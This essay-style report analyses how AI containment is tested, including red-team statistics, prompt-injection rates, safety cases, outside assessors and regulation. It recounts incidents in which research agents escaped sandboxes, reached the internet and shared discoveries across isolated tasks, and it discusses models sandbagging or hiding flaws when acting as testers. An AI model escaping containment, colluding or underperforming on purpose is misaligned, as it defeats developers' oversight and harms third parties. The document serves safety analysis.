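Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts to get an agent out of its sandbox, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability that all 300 would fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% for *p* = 1%. The test therefore rules out escape rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. When no attempt succeeds, the rule of three approximates this upper bound as three divided by the number of attempts.

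An escape rate of 1% is high for containment, because a developer would expect 100 escapes in 10,000 runs. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an escape, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million.

Small tests are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. UK AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and at that rate 35 runs would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one such run. Irregular's misdirected attacks happened in fewer than one in 10,000 simulations. A test of 300 runs has a 97% chance of missing a problem that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

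These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble what the barrier will face later. Both assumptions often fail. A firewall normally treats identical requests the same way, so sending one request 300 times provides little more information than sending it once. When testing fixed rules like these, varying the attempts matters more than making many of them.

Agents that communicate also break the assumption that their attempts on the boundary are independent. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the July incident. A tester who counted those as 1,200 separate attempts would have badly misjudged the boundary, because all the agents could use what one of them discovered.

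In the same incident, after OpenAI rebuilt the package server on 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Even if they had been independent, three failures would rule out only success rates above 63%, at 95% confidence. About a day and a half later, agents were on the internet again.

### One attempt and a hundred

Prompt injection is more likely to succeed when attackers can keep trying. Anthropic reports that on the benchmark described earlier, which the security startup Gray Swan runs, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when they had 100 attempts and could adapt. If all 100 attempts were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

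The lower measured figure is odd, because an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than one who doesn't. Rounding may explain it, since Anthropic gives the rate as "roughly" 0.1%, and a true rate of 0.06% would give 5.8% after 100 independent attempts.

Another possible explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose, for illustration, that 92% of the test scenarios are immune and that each attempt on the other 8% has a 1.25% chance of succeeding. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in about 5.7% of scenarios. More attempts would never take the figure above 8%, because the rest are immune. If Claude's results have this pattern, finding and protecting the weak scenarios would help more than a small improvement everywhere. We can't tell from the two published figures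 which explanation is right.

Neither figure covers types of attack that are missing from the sample, however many attempts the sample contains. One such attack was the harmful instruction from Claude's own user, which worked in 24 of 25 runs in Anthropic's February exercise.

The benchmark also measures how often attackers can fool the model, not how often anything gets past the boundary. These percentages therefore shouldn't be used as containment failure rates in a safety argument.

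### A sandbox that had passed its tests

In its first statement on the July incident, OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated". Five weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it "had tested and validated this sandbox" before agents escaped, but did not explain what the tests covered.

The statement may well be accurate. A sandbox can withstand everything its testers attempt and then fail against something else. The attackers in July were stronger than those in testing because they worked for a very long time and shared what they found. They also attacked a supporting service, which a test of the sandbox itself might never have covered. Passing a test is evidence about a particular attacker, target and configuration, and OpenAI's safety depended on all three staying roughly the same.

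According to The Stack, the *Financial Times* reported that earlier testing had shown that models could escape their environments and attempt real-world damage, and that someone had warned OpenAI that its approach to training could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. If this is right, part of the problem was how the company weighed its evidence. One demonstrated escape should count for more than many failed attempts, because it proves that escape is possible.

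Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports a related criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois. Alabi thinks OpenAI relied on a single assessment of the model's intent, made at the start of the test. A long task can create new risks as the agent gains capabilities, for example by finding a working password, so he believes each change should prompt a reassessment of what the agent can do, which tools it can use and whether the task should continue.

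OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, similarly treats a single measurement of what a frontier model can do as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may draw out more. A barrier strong enough for the measured ability may therefore already be too weak for the model's actual ability.

### Continual testing

OpenAI has responded by testing more often and having its models do much of the testing. In August, it was developing tools that would use its models to check its research environments regularly, examining software, supporting services and configuration together for flaws. Its existing security teams made the first assessments, and OpenAI planned to move towards continuous attacks by agents.

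By October the strongest models had attacked the new containment using a large amount of computing power. OpenAI reports that the models also found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated, in addition to the escapes from virtual machines and the new paths to the internet mentioned earlier. 日本時事新聞 reports that testing continues, with several of the strongest models working together to try to reach the internet or break through a boundary.

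September's escape is the best argument for testing continually. OpenAI had said on 26 August that it used its pause in training to harden and red-team its research environments. Less than four weeks later, an agent sent a question outside through a misconfigured service. The red team may have missed the misconfiguration, in which case more thorough testing would help, but if somebody introduced it afterwards, only repeated testing would.

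Using a model to test the containment of models like itself raises a problem of trust. The problem is smaller when the model reports an escape, because engineers can check the report by repeating the steps and don't have to rely on the model's description of itself.

A model's report that it found no flaw in the boundary is harder to interpret than a report that it found one. The model may have searched badly, not tried very hard, or found a flaw and not reported it. OpenAI's framework lists deliberate underperformance as an example of the lowest of three tiers of loss-of-control risk, where a model "may subtly underperform when instructed". This falls short of a model deciding by itself to protect an escape route, but it means that quite modest systems can underperform on purpose.

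There is also a case for using the same model as both tester and contained agent. If both work equally hard with equal access, the agent will probably miss any route that the tester honestly cannot find. Human testers can't provide this assurance, since models may notice things that people overlook. But the effort has to match, and a test by a few agents over an afternoon is weak evidence of what 1,200 agents could find by pooling their discoveries over several days.

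Software engineers have long planted known bugs in a program to estimate what share of the real ones a test will find. The same method can show whether a model is searching properly, unless the model recognises the planted flaw. It is safer to have people and other developers' models search as well. OpenAI's results so far justify using models as testers, because the models found real gaps, but a week in which they find nothing is not yet strong evidence that no gaps remain.

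### Joining the evidence into a safety case

None of these checks establishes by itself that a system is safe enough, so a safety case is meant to combine them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable. The setting is essential because a sandbox that is good enough for a spreadsheet task may be inadequate for a test of hacking ability.

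Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for the most capable AI models. It recommended that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, support research and outside reviewers, and consider using the cases to check compliance with future regulation.

A safety case starts with one broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each has evidence behind it. For the claim that models in training cannot send data to the internet, the structure might look like this:

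| Smaller claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The requirement covers the harm that matters | Threat model, study of past incidents |
| Every route out passes a barrier | Network map traced through each supporting service, configuration review |
| Each barrier works | Red-teaming, and proofs where they exist |
| The barriers do not fail together | Analysis of shared kernels, credentials and administrators |
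| The running system matches the design | Automated probes, checks before each run |
| Staff or software will stop a breach in time | Replay, drills with measured response times |

The first row concerns the requirement, the next three concern the design, and the last two concern the system in operation. Writing out the argument makes gaps easier to see. In July, OpenAI's "tested and validated" claim could have gone in the third row, but the second row would have been empty because the route through the package server had no adequate barrier.

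Careless arithmetic does the most damage in the fourth row. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if an attacker who defeats the first barrier has a 10% chance of also defeating the second, perhaps because both rely on the same administrator's password, both fail once in 1,000 attempts. Testing each barrier separately would not show which case applies.

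The people who write safety cases usually want to conclude that the system is safe, which is a well-known weakness of the method. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI company that has already paid for a training run has a similar incentive to assume that its sandbox works. Critics who are free to attack the safety case can partly counteract this bias.

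In September, OpenAI said that the documentation it wanted before any frontier RL run continues would ideally amount to a safety case. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of AI ability brings unplanned complexity. Its first guidelines covered technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

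OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November and introduced safety cases alongside the reviews that a model must pass between stages. According to 日本時事新聞, each review must evaluate the safeguards as well as the model, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. An internal group of safety leaders can examine the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, so people within OpenAI's organisation still decide how much evidence is enough.

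No developer appears to have published a full safety case that rests mainly on containment. OpenAI has published some of the material for one, including its containment design, an account of how the previous design failed, and the kinds of gaps its models found. Moon and Varshney's proof could support one claim about one small framework. A safety case has to connect such parts into an argument, and nobody outside the companies can yet check whether the connections are sound.

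### Outside assessors

Until this autumn, outside evaluators mostly tested models for dangerous abilities and looked for loopholes that developers had missed. Anthropic and OpenAI have now each invited some of these evaluators into the company, on different terms.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared the six to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

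Even a narrow right to redact can remove much of the evidence from a published assessment. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says has raised concern in the field. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers could see METR's conclusion but had to trust METR for much of the evidence behind it. Developers would be at least as tempted to redact details of a sandbox's weak points, and with better reason, since those details could help an attacker.

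OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Containment is therefore at most part of their work. Each has an agreed scope and works in a secure environment at OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes.

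Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the actual access is much narrower. Only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's Slack messages. Apollo Research has said that its assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list.

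OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and can get statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally.

Von Arx has the stronger argument on containment. An internal team saw agents using the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand its significance. An assessor who read only official documents in June would probably have learned nothing about it, but one who could read staff discussions or talk to anyone might have found out.

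The earlier investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much a small amount of access can achieve, and the limits of that access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. METR had planned for two, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, the second time to provide a fuller set of transcripts after METR noted that the material it had was incomplete. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

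That is good evidence about how the agents behaved. But OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem were outside the report's scope, so it provides no independent support for the new containment. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings and helped identify changes, but it was working as OpenAI's adviser, and outsiders know about its work mainly through OpenAI.

### What outsiders can check for themselves

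Published claims about containment differ a great deal in how much an outsider has to take on trust.

| Subject | What someone outside can examine | What rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | The program's code, which Anthropic has published | How it performs in Anthropic's internal use |
| Prompt injection against Claude | A benchmark that another company runs | The rates Anthropic chose to report |
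| The July incident | Hugging Face's own systems, and the transcripts METR reviewed | How OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand |
| OpenAI's offline training | Whatever falls within the assessors' agreed scope | The red-team results, and whether the repairs work |

Publishing code gives outsiders the most information, since anyone who doubts the boundary can read the program and try to break it. This suits Claude Code, which runs on customers' machines. Publishing would be much harder for a research cluster, where the configuration matters as much as the code and an exact description would help attackers. For such systems, the best substitute is probably an assessor with good access and a right to publish the findings.

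Ordinary security audits do not fill the gap. OpenAI says that recognised information-security standards and outside evaluations support its security programme, which protects assets such as customer data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These checks are useful, but confirming that a company manages its passwords properly does not show that a sandbox can contain 1,200 cooperating agents.

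OpenAI's report that its own models escaped from hardened virtual machines is more credible than its report that it has since fixed the problem, because it has little reason to invent an escape. There is also reason to doubt the fix because the September escape came after an earlier round of hardening.

### What the law requires

Two sets of rules apply to the largest developers, and neither prescribes a containment architecture in any detail.

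California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the measures. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also report certain critical safety incidents to the state. The loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or injury, so an escape that damages only computer systems would fall outside it.

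The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring containment. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security measures include sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines, to guard against insider threats, which include a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage its developer. A company may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. This part of the Code is mainly about keeping the model's weights from getting out, but in July the agents attacked someone else without the weights leaving.

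OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both. The framework applies to released models and, only "in some cases", to internal ones, where a model might get around oversight. The limited coverage of internal models matters because the model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Evading the developer's controls counts as a form of loss of control, but the framework is concerned with severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

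When OpenAI accepts a remaining risk under the framework, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them. This is close to a safety case, and it could be valuable for containment if those conditions included a more capable model or a new supporting service. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework gets a formal review at least every 12 months, and needs updating sooner if a model's capabilities change materially. OpenAI changed its research containment substantially between August and November, so a yearly review alone would be far too slow.

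California's act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that says it has "tested and validated" a sandbox therefore takes some legal risk if it did neither, but the act does not require it to publish the tests.
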